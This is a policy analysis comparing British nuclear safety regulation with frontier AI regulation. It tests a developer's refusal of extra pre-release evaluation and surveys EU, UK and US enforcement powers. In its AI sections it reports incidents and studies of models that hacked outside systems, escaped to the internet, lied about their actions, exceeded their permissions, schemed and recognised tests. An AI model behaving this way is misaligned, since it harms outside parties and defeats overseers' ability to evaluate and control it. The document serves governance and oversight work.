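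ONR and HSE do not have the same conflicts, because ONR does not promote nuclear power and HSE does not collect oil revenue. Evidence about how they behave is more ambiguous. In a 2024 survey of ONR's stakeholders with 150 responses, 72 per cent agreed that it acted proportionately. That could mean ONR is fair, but firms would also be happy with a regulator they had captured. The Taskforce's complaint that ONR is too cautious is evidence against capture, although some businesses profit from caution. ONR told the Taskforce that parts of the supply chain had an incentive to make safety cases more complicated than necessary. A regulator that comes to see 800-page submissions as normal may therefore be serving the interests of the consultants who write them.

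### Independence from ministers

A government that wants more power stations can weaken a regulator as effectively as the industry can. In 2014, Parliament made the Office for Nuclear Regulation a public corporation, separate from the Health and Safety Executive. Ministers answer for the Office's overall performance but have no responsibility for its regulatory decisions.

Until this year, ONR also had a sponsor with no stake in building reactors, the Department for Work and Pensions. The department oversaw ONR's governance and finances to keep its management away from the energy and defence ministers. The 2022 BEIS review found that this worked well and that ONR considered the structure fundamental to its independence, but it left open another arrangement if that would clearly be more efficient.

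On 2 July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship of ONR would move on 1 August to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which is responsible for getting new nuclear plants built. The department will not be able to overrule inspectors, and the grant makes up less than 5 per cent of ONR's budget. But it will hear ONR's requests for money and judge ONR's performance while also answering for any delay to its own projects. The move is a step in the wrong direction, though it stops well short of the arrangement in Japan before Fukushima, where the regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

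Ministers have also become more direct about what they want. In November 2025 the then Prime Minister issued a "strategic steer" asking the nuclear sector to modernise and expand, according to the UK government's response to the Taskforce. The then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, later asked regulators and companies in an open letter to examine their approach to risk and reply within six months. ONR replied in September that it could be more agile and remain "unwavering on safety".

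Some political direction is legitimate. How much risk a country should accept from nuclear power is partly a question of values, and elected ministers have a better claim to answer it than engineers do. The Taskforce proposed that the government should define tolerable risk, using its existing power to give ONR directions. Regulators would then treat a risk at or below the "broadly acceptable" level as ALARP unless they had strong and compelling reasons not to. This might help inspectors, because nobody could accuse them of inventing the standard. They would still have to judge whether a firm's estimate of its risk was believable, which ministers are in no position to do.

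### Growth, climate and national security

The government's plan to let ONR consider growth, climate and national security goes further. ONR had asked for part of this in May 2025, when it told the Taskforce that it wanted a clear legal basis for applying "energy security and national security" to its decisions.

ONR might use national priorities to decide which work to do first. Canada's regulator already favours reactor designs that are likely to be built there, and ONR wants a similar system. ONR's policy on targeting also counts a failure to support the industry's growth plans as a kind of harm, but none of this changes how safe a reactor has to be.

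ONR might also weigh the national interest when it decides whether a plant is safe enough. Suppose a reactor is due to shut for an inspection in January, when the country is short of electricity. With the new power, ONR could let it run at reduced output until March because a blackout might endanger more people than the delay. An explicit power might also make such decisions more honest, because ONR could explain how much weight it gave the national interest, which outsiders could not tell in the case of HMS Albion.

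*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 39 Essex, questions how far ministers' strategic direction may lawfully influence a regulator that has to exercise its own judgement. If ONR appeared to put speed ahead of its statutory duties, opponents of a project could ask a court to review the decision. Judges usually defer to regulators on technical matters, but might be less willing to if they saw that political pressure had changed the regulator's standards.

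New legislation could answer part of this by changing ONR's duties, so that ONR would no longer be acting outside them. But ONR would still need to hire economists and energy analysts to check firms' claims about the national interest, or ask another public body for the figures.

The barristers also worry about concentrating power. The Taskforce wants a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members, led by the Chief Nuclear Inspector, to settle disputes between regulators and have the final say on substantial decisions. At present several regulators examine a project under different laws, so they have some chance to notice one another's mistakes. A single body under clearer ministerial direction might be easier to influence. It could support an inspector against a powerful firm, but firms might learn to ignore inspectors and wait for the Commission to decide.

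Much of this still needs legislation. In May, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) promised a Nuclear Regulation Bill, with the stated aims including stronger regulator capability and capacity. In late July, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) noted that the speech gave very little detail of the bill's contents. The government says the Commission will be fully working by summer 2028. Until then, ONR is the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). The Energy Independence Bill, which the government introduced in November, is a separate measure.

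Offshore regulation may move in the same direction. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that a planned Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen the duty of certain regulators, including HSE, to consider economic growth, and would let ministers give them strategic steers.

Parliament could limit the danger by requiring ministers to publish every steer and forbidding steers about a particular plant or company. It could also require a regulator that accepts a higher risk for the sake of growth or security to publish its reasons and an estimate of the extra risk. Ministers could still set priorities, but they would find it harder to protect a favoured project from an inspector's difficult questions.

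## Testing a frontier AI developer's claim

Suppose a law required frontier developers to reduce catastrophic risk so far as is reasonably practicable. A developer has finished training a model and wants to release it on Monday. Some of its staff want two more weeks of safety evaluation to test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The managers say the delay is not reasonably practicable. A regulator could test that claim much as ONR would test an operator's refusal to install a separate power supply, by asking the developer for its evidence, the relevant good practice, the options it rejected and the cost of the delay.

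### What the developer has already written down

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are company policies for measuring and limiting the risks of their models, and system cards, which describe the risks of one model and what the developer did about them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that developers already present risk reductions in system cards, though only implicitly. However, a system card is not an option study, and here the regulator needs to know about a test that the developer decided not to run.

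Internal records are more promising. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy highly capable models until it has "sufficiently minimized" their risks. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If such a group had recommended the two-week evaluation and the leaders had refused, the regulator should ask for that recommendation first. ONR similarly requires nuclear licensees to report rejected advice.

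"Sufficiently minimized" is a weaker standard than ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). A developer can meet it by reaching a level of risk it considers low enough. Under ALARP, the developer would still have to consider what more it could reasonably do, so proof that it followed its own framework would not settle the dispute.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines that come closer to nuclear practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety case, that each be able to veto the run, and that their performance reviews take account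 of it. This would be useful to a regulator, which could question a named manager about a decision not to use the veto.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover release. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review each time a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. The regulator could ask for the review that preceded Monday's release. It could also ask for records of how the model behaved during internal use, which may have lasted weeks.

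Outside assessors are another source of evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. One, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion", meaning that OpenAI did not accidentally reward the model for working against its developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

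Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). A regulator would need to find an engineer who thought the work needed two more weeks, but an assessor who has to ask for each extra interview may never meet that person.

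### Good practice among developers

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Developers typically plan to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. This practice supports requiring some testing before release, but not requiring a specific number of days of it.

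More detailed standards may follow. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. These companies know more than anyone else about what such tests involve. But a regulator would be judging the three companies by a standard they had written together, and would have to decide for itself whether that standard was good enough.

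A two-week evaluation may be reasonable even if no developer runs one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost and found a breach of the duty of care. The case concerned negligence rather than a British safety duty, although the reasoning resembles that in *Edwards*. It was also easier to decide than a case about the evaluation would be, because anyone could look up the price of a radio.

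### Rivals' practices and past pauses

If a rival spent two weeks on a similar evaluation before releasing a similar model, the developer can hardly claim that such an evaluation is impossible. HSE made a similar comparison with the Finnish EPR when it asked why the British version lacked a non-computerised backup. The developer's own past conduct may weaken its claim just as much. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work for safety reasons several times.

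| Company and month of announcement or decision | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | A break-in by its AI agents and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
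| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Dishonesty about its actions and exceeding its permission |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

The August pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that stopped training for two weeks after such an incident would struggle to argue that a two-week pause is always too long.

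The developer could still distinguish a pause in training, which postpones a future product, from a delay to release, which holds back income from a finished one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security work had brought "great cost and delays", so a developer could use its own history to show how large the sacrifice is. OpenAI also had fresh evidence of danger, which justified a greater sacrifice. Anthropic's delay is therefore a better precedent for the regulator. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay.

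Even a clear precedent shows only that a company can afford to stop. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring during the summer. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The earlier work may have prevented other escapes, but nobody can count them. Anthropic has moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, but the total does not show how many of those issues would have led to serious harm.

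GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that evaluation works. OpenAI's tests found that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission, so the company cancelled the release. But these tests were part of OpenAI's normal programme, so they do not show that another two weeks of testing would find anything new.

A regulator should also be careful how it uses such precedents, because companies will pause less often, or call the pause something else, if every voluntary pause becomes evidence against the company that paused. HSE's nuclear inspectors created a similar problem in 2006 when they lowered some dose targets because the industry had done well. The regulator could treat a past pause as proof that a measure is feasible without making that measure the new minimum.

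### Which options did the developer consider?

The managers have described two options, releasing on Monday or waiting two weeks. Like the reactor operator's option study, their account leaves out the intermediate options. The developer could spend four days testing only the most dangerous abilities. It could release the model to a few hundred vetted customers while the full evaluation continues, or release it without the tools that let it act on the internet.

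It could also monitor the model more closely for the first two weeks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of research work uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. If running the new model for customers costs $5 million a day, monitoring at the same rate for 14 days would cost $14 million, far less than most delays. But monitors can detect an attack only once it has started, and they are useless if the developer lets people download the model and run it themselves.

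The regulator should then ask why the evaluation had to come at the end. Feakins and his colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one step. If the developer had begun its evaluation on a nearly finished version of the model, it might have lost only a day or two. A developer that fixes its launch date first and then complains about the delay has caused much of that delay itself.

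Some tests have to wait for the final version of the model, because late training can change how it behaves. The developer should be able to say which tests these are.

### What does the delay cost?

Suppose the developer says each day of delay costs $20 million, so a 14-day evaluation would cost $280 million. Customers will keep paying for the old model during the delay, so the loss is only the extra profit the new one would have earned. If nine of the 14 days overlap with other work that must happen before the launch, the evaluation adds only five days and costs $100 million at $20 million a day.

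The developer might add that some customers would leave for a rival and never return. This is a legitimate cost, but it is easy to exaggerate, and the regulator could check what happened after earlier delays. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to ruin the company. The evidence is weak, however, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and share prices move for many reasons.

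If the regulator accepts the $280 million and values the possible disaster at $10 billion, the calculation is:

$280 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.028

The evaluation must therefore cut the probability of the disaster by 2.8 percentage points to break even. At a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to run it if it cut the probability by at least 0.28 points.

The result depends heavily on which disaster the parties have in mind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe. The last row of this table uses $200 billion.

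| Cost of delay | Value of harm | Cut needed to break even | Cut needed at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280 million | $10 billion | 2.8 points | 0.28 points |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| $280 million | $200 billion | 0.14 points | 0.014 points |

Because an evaluation cannot remove more risk than there is, the one in the first row can break even only if releasing the model without it carries at least a 2.8 per cent (about 1 in 36) chance of a $10 billion disaster. No developer would admit to such a risk, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis a developer could refuse the evaluation by claiming almost any lower figure. At a factor of 10, the minimum falls to about 1 in 360, which is still more than most developers would admit to.

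A very low risk estimate makes any further precaution look not worth its cost. To illustrate what a safety case might contain, Buhl and colleagues use a target of less than one chance in 10 million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a developer claimed the same probability for the $10 billion disaster, eliminating the risk would be worth only $1,000 a year. The regulator would have to dispute that estimate before arguing about the cost of delay.

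### Why nobody can estimate the benefit

The evaluation prevents a disaster only if the model has a serious flaw, the extra tests find it, and the developer then fixes it or withholds the model. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 per cent without the evaluation, the tests have a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw responsible, and the developer has an 80 per cent chance of dealing with it once found. The evaluation then cuts the chance of disaster by 0.24 percentage points, just short of the 0.28 required. If the tests had a 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the cut would be 0.32 points, and the developer would have to run them.

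Nobody has the data to distinguish 30 per cent from 40 per cent, and the starting figure of 1 per cent is even more doubtful. If the true chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, even a perfect evaluation fails the test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 0.28 per cent, the developer would need about 1,070 releases without a disaster. Those releases would also have to be equally risky, which is unrealistic when each model differs from the last.

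According to Feakins and his colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that one training method reduced scheming in laboratory tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The drop is large, but nobody knows whether the chance of a real disaster fell by the same proportion. If part of the drop came from the model learning to recognise tests, the real improvement would be smaller.

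The regulator could hire economists to produce a more elaborate calculation, but they would have to invent the same inputs the developer did.

Who bears the burden of proof may therefore decide the case. Under a presumption in favour of adopting a measure, like HSE's, a developer that could not estimate the evaluation's benefit would have to run it. If the inspector had to prove the breach, as in the tribunal case about TMF Dordon, the same uncertainty would help the developer.

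If the burden does not settle the matter, the regulator should ask what the extra tests would look for that earlier ones missed, whether the model has already shown warning signs, and how quickly the developer could withdraw it. Both parties should also say which results would stop the release. The regulator has no safety reason to ask for a delay if it cannot name such a result. If the managers would release the model whatever the tests showed, the evaluation would not reduce the risk, and the regulator would have a much more serious problem than a two-week delay.

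The developer would probably be right to refuse the two weeks for a minor update that had passed the same tests twice. But if the model can now work for days without supervision and the developer has tested it only on short tasks, the demand would be reasonable, even though nobody could show that the two weeks cut the risk by 0.28 points.

A developer that says the risk is too low to justify testing may be assuming what the tests would measure. This is a persuasive reason to ask for two more weeks of testing, but it would also justify another two weeks after those, and so on indefinitely. The regulator could stop asking once a new round of tests mostly repeats the findings of the last.

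### Would restraint only help competitors?

The developer also argues that if it waits, a less careful company will release a similar model first and the world will be no safer.

Anthropic's 2026 policy contains a version of this. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But in the same essay he called for the industry to slow down and announced a six-week delay at Anthropic. He evidently thinks a company can show some restraint without letting its rivals take the lead.

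Under the British approach, the developer could count the customers it would lose, because lost profit is part of the sacrifice. It could not count the danger from a rival's model, which lies outside its own undertaking and would be the rival's responsibility. Similarly, Site A in ONR's example could not count Site B's spending.

This rule may suit nuclear power better than AI. If one reactor stays shut for two weeks, the operators of other reactors have no reason to take more risks. But AI companies watch each other closely, and a delay by one may encourage another to hurry. The rule could therefore increase risk if it caused a careful developer to lose its lead to a reckless one.

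But two weeks is a small part of the lead that developers describe. Amodei said the leading American companies are usually a few months or less apart, and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months, WPXI reported. A two-week delay would use up 4 to 8 per cent of the lead over Chinese models, and Anthropic's six weeks would use up 12 to 23 per cent. The argument is stronger against repeated delays. A developer that released five models a year and waited two weeks each time would lose ten weeks, and might reasonably ask the regulator to consider the total.

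The developer would also have trouble proving that its rivals are less careful. OpenAI complained that it has to make such safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer that does not know how careful its rivals are cannot show that its own restraint makes the world more dangerous. It also has an interest in assuming that they are less careful.

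OpenAI prefers to solve this through shared standards, so that cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. That seems right for companies under the same law, since the regulator could require a comparable evaluation from each. But the standards would not bind foreign developers. Parliament could let the regulator consider national security, as the UK government plans to let ONR do, but the regulator would then need its own information about foreign laboratories so that it does not have to take the developer's word for what they are doing.

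### AI safety cases and their critics

The developer could make its argument in a safety case for the release. Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, divide an AI safety case into four parts:

- the **objectives** that define "safe enough"
- the **arguments** that the model meets them
- the **evidence** for those arguments
- the **scope** within which they hold

One example is an "inability argument", in which the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, for example that the model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and supports each with test results.

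This would help a regulator in the two-week dispute ask which claim the missing evaluation was supposed to support. The developer would have a good reason to leave the evaluation out if no claim depended on it, and otherwise would have to explain what other evidence it had. But the inability argument will become harder to use as models improve, and Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They also accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

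Feakins and his colleagues at York support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In one published example, they found test evidence attached directly to a claim, with no argument explaining why it was sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which people write a document to confirm a decision they have already made. Haddon-Cave found much the same in the Nimrod safety case. According to the York researchers, the AI researcher Greenblatt would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They reply that writing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development, though they would have to persuade developers to write one that way.

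Nuclear methods may not work for AI at all. Nuclear engineers have few major accidents to learn from, but they can count how often pumps and valves fail and use those rates to estimate the risk of an accident. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to struggle, because frontier AI is highly uncertain and does not behave predictably. But they think that ALARP and hazard logs (running records of dangers and what people have done about them) could transfer.

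Incidents may eventually provide some data. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet, and near misses in one model may be weak evidence about the next. The regulator could still learn from them which kinds of failure to look for.

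Models also change too quickly for the timetables used in nuclear and offshore regulation. ONR took 29 months to agree to the restart at Hunterston, and offshore operators review their safety cases every five years. OpenAI had a candidate for GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A regulator that spent six months on each safety case would often be assessing a model that customers had stopped using.

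Buhl and colleagues offer a partial answer. In their example, the safety case includes a margin for some further training and a year of expected improvements in how people use the model. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Much like EDF's limit of 350 cracked bricks, the margin would be a limit that the developer had set and the regulator could enforce. The regulator also wouldn't have to review every small update, provided it could measure when a model had crossed the limit.

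OpenAI has proposed basing capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A developer that chose both the measure and the software would have considerable control over when it needed a new safety case.

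The tests may not represent real use either. In the earlier valve example, the inspector could see from the test records that the temperature was wrong. But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, and the results may not show this. OpenAI's September guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set a threshold at which this blocks further progress. If a model recognised most of its tests, two more weeks of the same tests would provide almost no useful evidence, and the regulator should ask for different ones.

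OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as nuclear ones, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For now, the numerical parts of nuclear practice will probably transfer badly to AI. Written claims, lists of rejected options and records of disagreement should transfer much better, because they do not depend on failure rates.

### Principles or fixed rules?

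A legislator could avoid disputes over a developer's claim by requiring at least 14 days of evaluation before every release, which an inspector could enforce by checking dates. But a developer could fill the time with tests it expected the model to pass, and the rule would delay harmless updates as much as dangerous models.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe, and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. It also recommends that regulators and third parties supervise developers closely in the meantime. Its reasons are similar to those for goal-setting in the North Sea: safety methods are immature, the risks change quickly, and developers are best placed to invent better precautions.

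Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. These assumptions are compatible, as ONR's inspectors showed when they challenged the EPR without designing a reactor. But they are harder to reconcile in a dispute like this one. A regulator that did not know whether the extra tests were any good could not judge the developer's refusal, and a broad principle would leave it with little to enforce. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong, and say that governments should urgently build up regulators' capacity.

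European law may already contain something like the British duty. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as a form of ALARP, under which providers must reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But he also says the Act requires them to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, which sounds more like OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized". The requirements also apply to systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications, and the Act deals separately with general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

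Some developers now say they want binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Amodei wants developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and he wants regulators to be able to block training or release. These proposals would give the regulator a chance to question a developer before it announces a launch date.

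A mixture of fixed rules and a general duty would suit the two-week dispute best. Fixed rules could require the developer to notify the regulator a set number of days before release, keep its test records, and report any safety recommendation that its managers had rejected. An inspector could check all of these without being an expert in AI. The law could leave the choice of tests to the developer, under a general duty to do whatever more was reasonably practicable. The regulator would still need people who could judge which tests were useful, but they would learn about a rejected test from the developer's report instead of having to discover it themselves.

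## The powers, access and staff of today's AI authorities

If a developer refused to spend two more weeks on evaluation, what the authorities could do would vary by jurisdiction. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, could demand documents, test the model and fine the company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, could test the model if the developer agreed. California, and New York from January 2027, could ask whether the developer had followed its own safety plan.

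| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the developer | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | None | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Similar to California's, with a more detailed framework |
| Information | Can demand documents | Whatever developers offer | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and quarterly risk summaries | Incident reports within 72 hours |
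| Access to models | Can run its own evaluation | By voluntary agreement | No power | No power |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Stopping a release | Can tell the developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | No power | No power | No power |

Only the AI Office has most of the powers that a challenge requires, and it has barely begun to use them. AISI has more experience of testing frontier models but has no power to give orders.

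### Reducing risk or following a plan

California's law, SB 53, applies its strictest rules only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), points out that the framework's commitments are legally binding.

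If a firm promised in its framework to spend two weeks on evaluation before every major release, California could enforce that promise, but it would have little to enforce if the firm promised only "appropriate" testing, even if extra tests were cheap and useful. A nuclear plant's operating rules also come from the firm, but ONR can reject a safety case whose limits are too loose. California cannot reject a framework because it covers the required topics badly. The law may even encourage vaguer frameworks, because a firm can be fined for breaking any specific commitment it makes.

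New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and follows California's approach.

The EU AI Act requires developers whose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, try to find their weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Because the duty concerns the risk itself, a developer cannot satisfy it just by following a plan that leaves a serious risk untouched. But the Act does not specify how far the developer must go. It has no gross disproportion test, and under its accompanying code of practice, developers largely set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

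The code is a little like a British Approved Code of Practice. It is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A company that has not, such as Meta, must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines warning that such companies may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

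The code also states that evaluators should have adequate time with a model before release, and recommends at least 20 business days, or four weeks. This is the best available answer to the managers who want to release on Monday. It is twice as long as the evaluation in dispute and far more specific than anything the developers' policies have in common. The managers could reply that the figure is only a recommendation, or that their evaluators had already spent four weeks with a nearly finished version. Either reply would require them to produce dates and test records, which an inspector can check.

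### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

It sent its first requests for information later that month, probably on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by then.

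One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

It is not quite clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is misleading. The rules for general-purpose models are stricter. The Commission can also fine a developer for failing to comply with a request, so ignoring one because of its title would be risky.

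OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain the summer's break-ins, in which their models hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In the two-week dispute, the AI Office could similarly decide that the system card is not enough and ask for the internal records.

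Developers' employees can also write to the Office through its whistleblower tool. California gives special protection to staff who assess or manage risk if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of SB 53. An engineer who only thought that the company should take two more weeks might not qualify, unless the company's framework had promised that time.

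The Commission used to find it harder to get access to models than to documents. By May, three months before the Office's powers took effect, it had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to one of its models. The Commission can now demand access for an evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. However, the enforcement reported so far consists of questions, and nobody yet knows how well the Office would test a model that its developer did not want it to see.

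That will depend mostly on its staff. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. It recruits many of its technical specialists as contract agents on the EU's standard pay scales, so it cannot match an offer from a developer. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel can help with a single difficult question, such as whether a test measures what the developer claims, but its members have other jobs and cannot follow a company week by week.

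### What a fine is worth

Suppose the developer in the two-week dispute has an annual turnover of $20 billion. The largest European fine would be:

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

The full fine would be $600 million, which equals 30 days of delay at $20 million a day. The evaluation would cost $280 million, so a developer would run it if refusing were certain to bring the full fine. If the developer put the chance of that fine below about 47 per cent, it would save money on average by refusing. In practice the chance would be much lower, because the Commission would have to prove a breach of a vaguely worded duty and would probably start with a smaller fine.

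California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals what a company would lose by delaying a launch for 72 minutes. The penalty could affect a company's reputation, but no company would postpone a launch to avoid it.

Taking the model off the European market would start to cost the developer money at once and would last until the developer satisfied the Office, whereas the developer could contest a fine in court for years. Suppose a fifth of the new model's extra profit, or $4 million a day, comes from the EU. A ban would then take 150 days to cost as much as the largest fine. It would also keep the model away from European customers while its safety was in doubt.

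It is still weaker than ONR's power to keep a reactor shut. The developer does not need permission to release a model, so the Office has to act after the launch unless it hears of the plan beforehand. The developer would also keep earning the other $16 million a day. If it defied the ban, it would face a fine under the Act, subject to the same 3 per cent limit, although business customers would probably stop buying long before then.

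A government has already halted a frontier model much faster. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to foreigners. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a speaker in the House of Lords as saying Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to act.

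Officials used export law, so they did not need to win an argument about the models' safety or understand the models as well as Anthropic did. The episode shows that a state can stop a release if the company is within its reach. It also shows the danger of that power, since paying customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

### Testing by invitation in Britain

AISI can often get access to a model before the public does. A minister told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

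Those tests can reveal things a developer ought to know before launch. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task, The Next Web reported on 28 September. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. A regulator with such a result could name a specific danger to investigate in two more weeks of testing.

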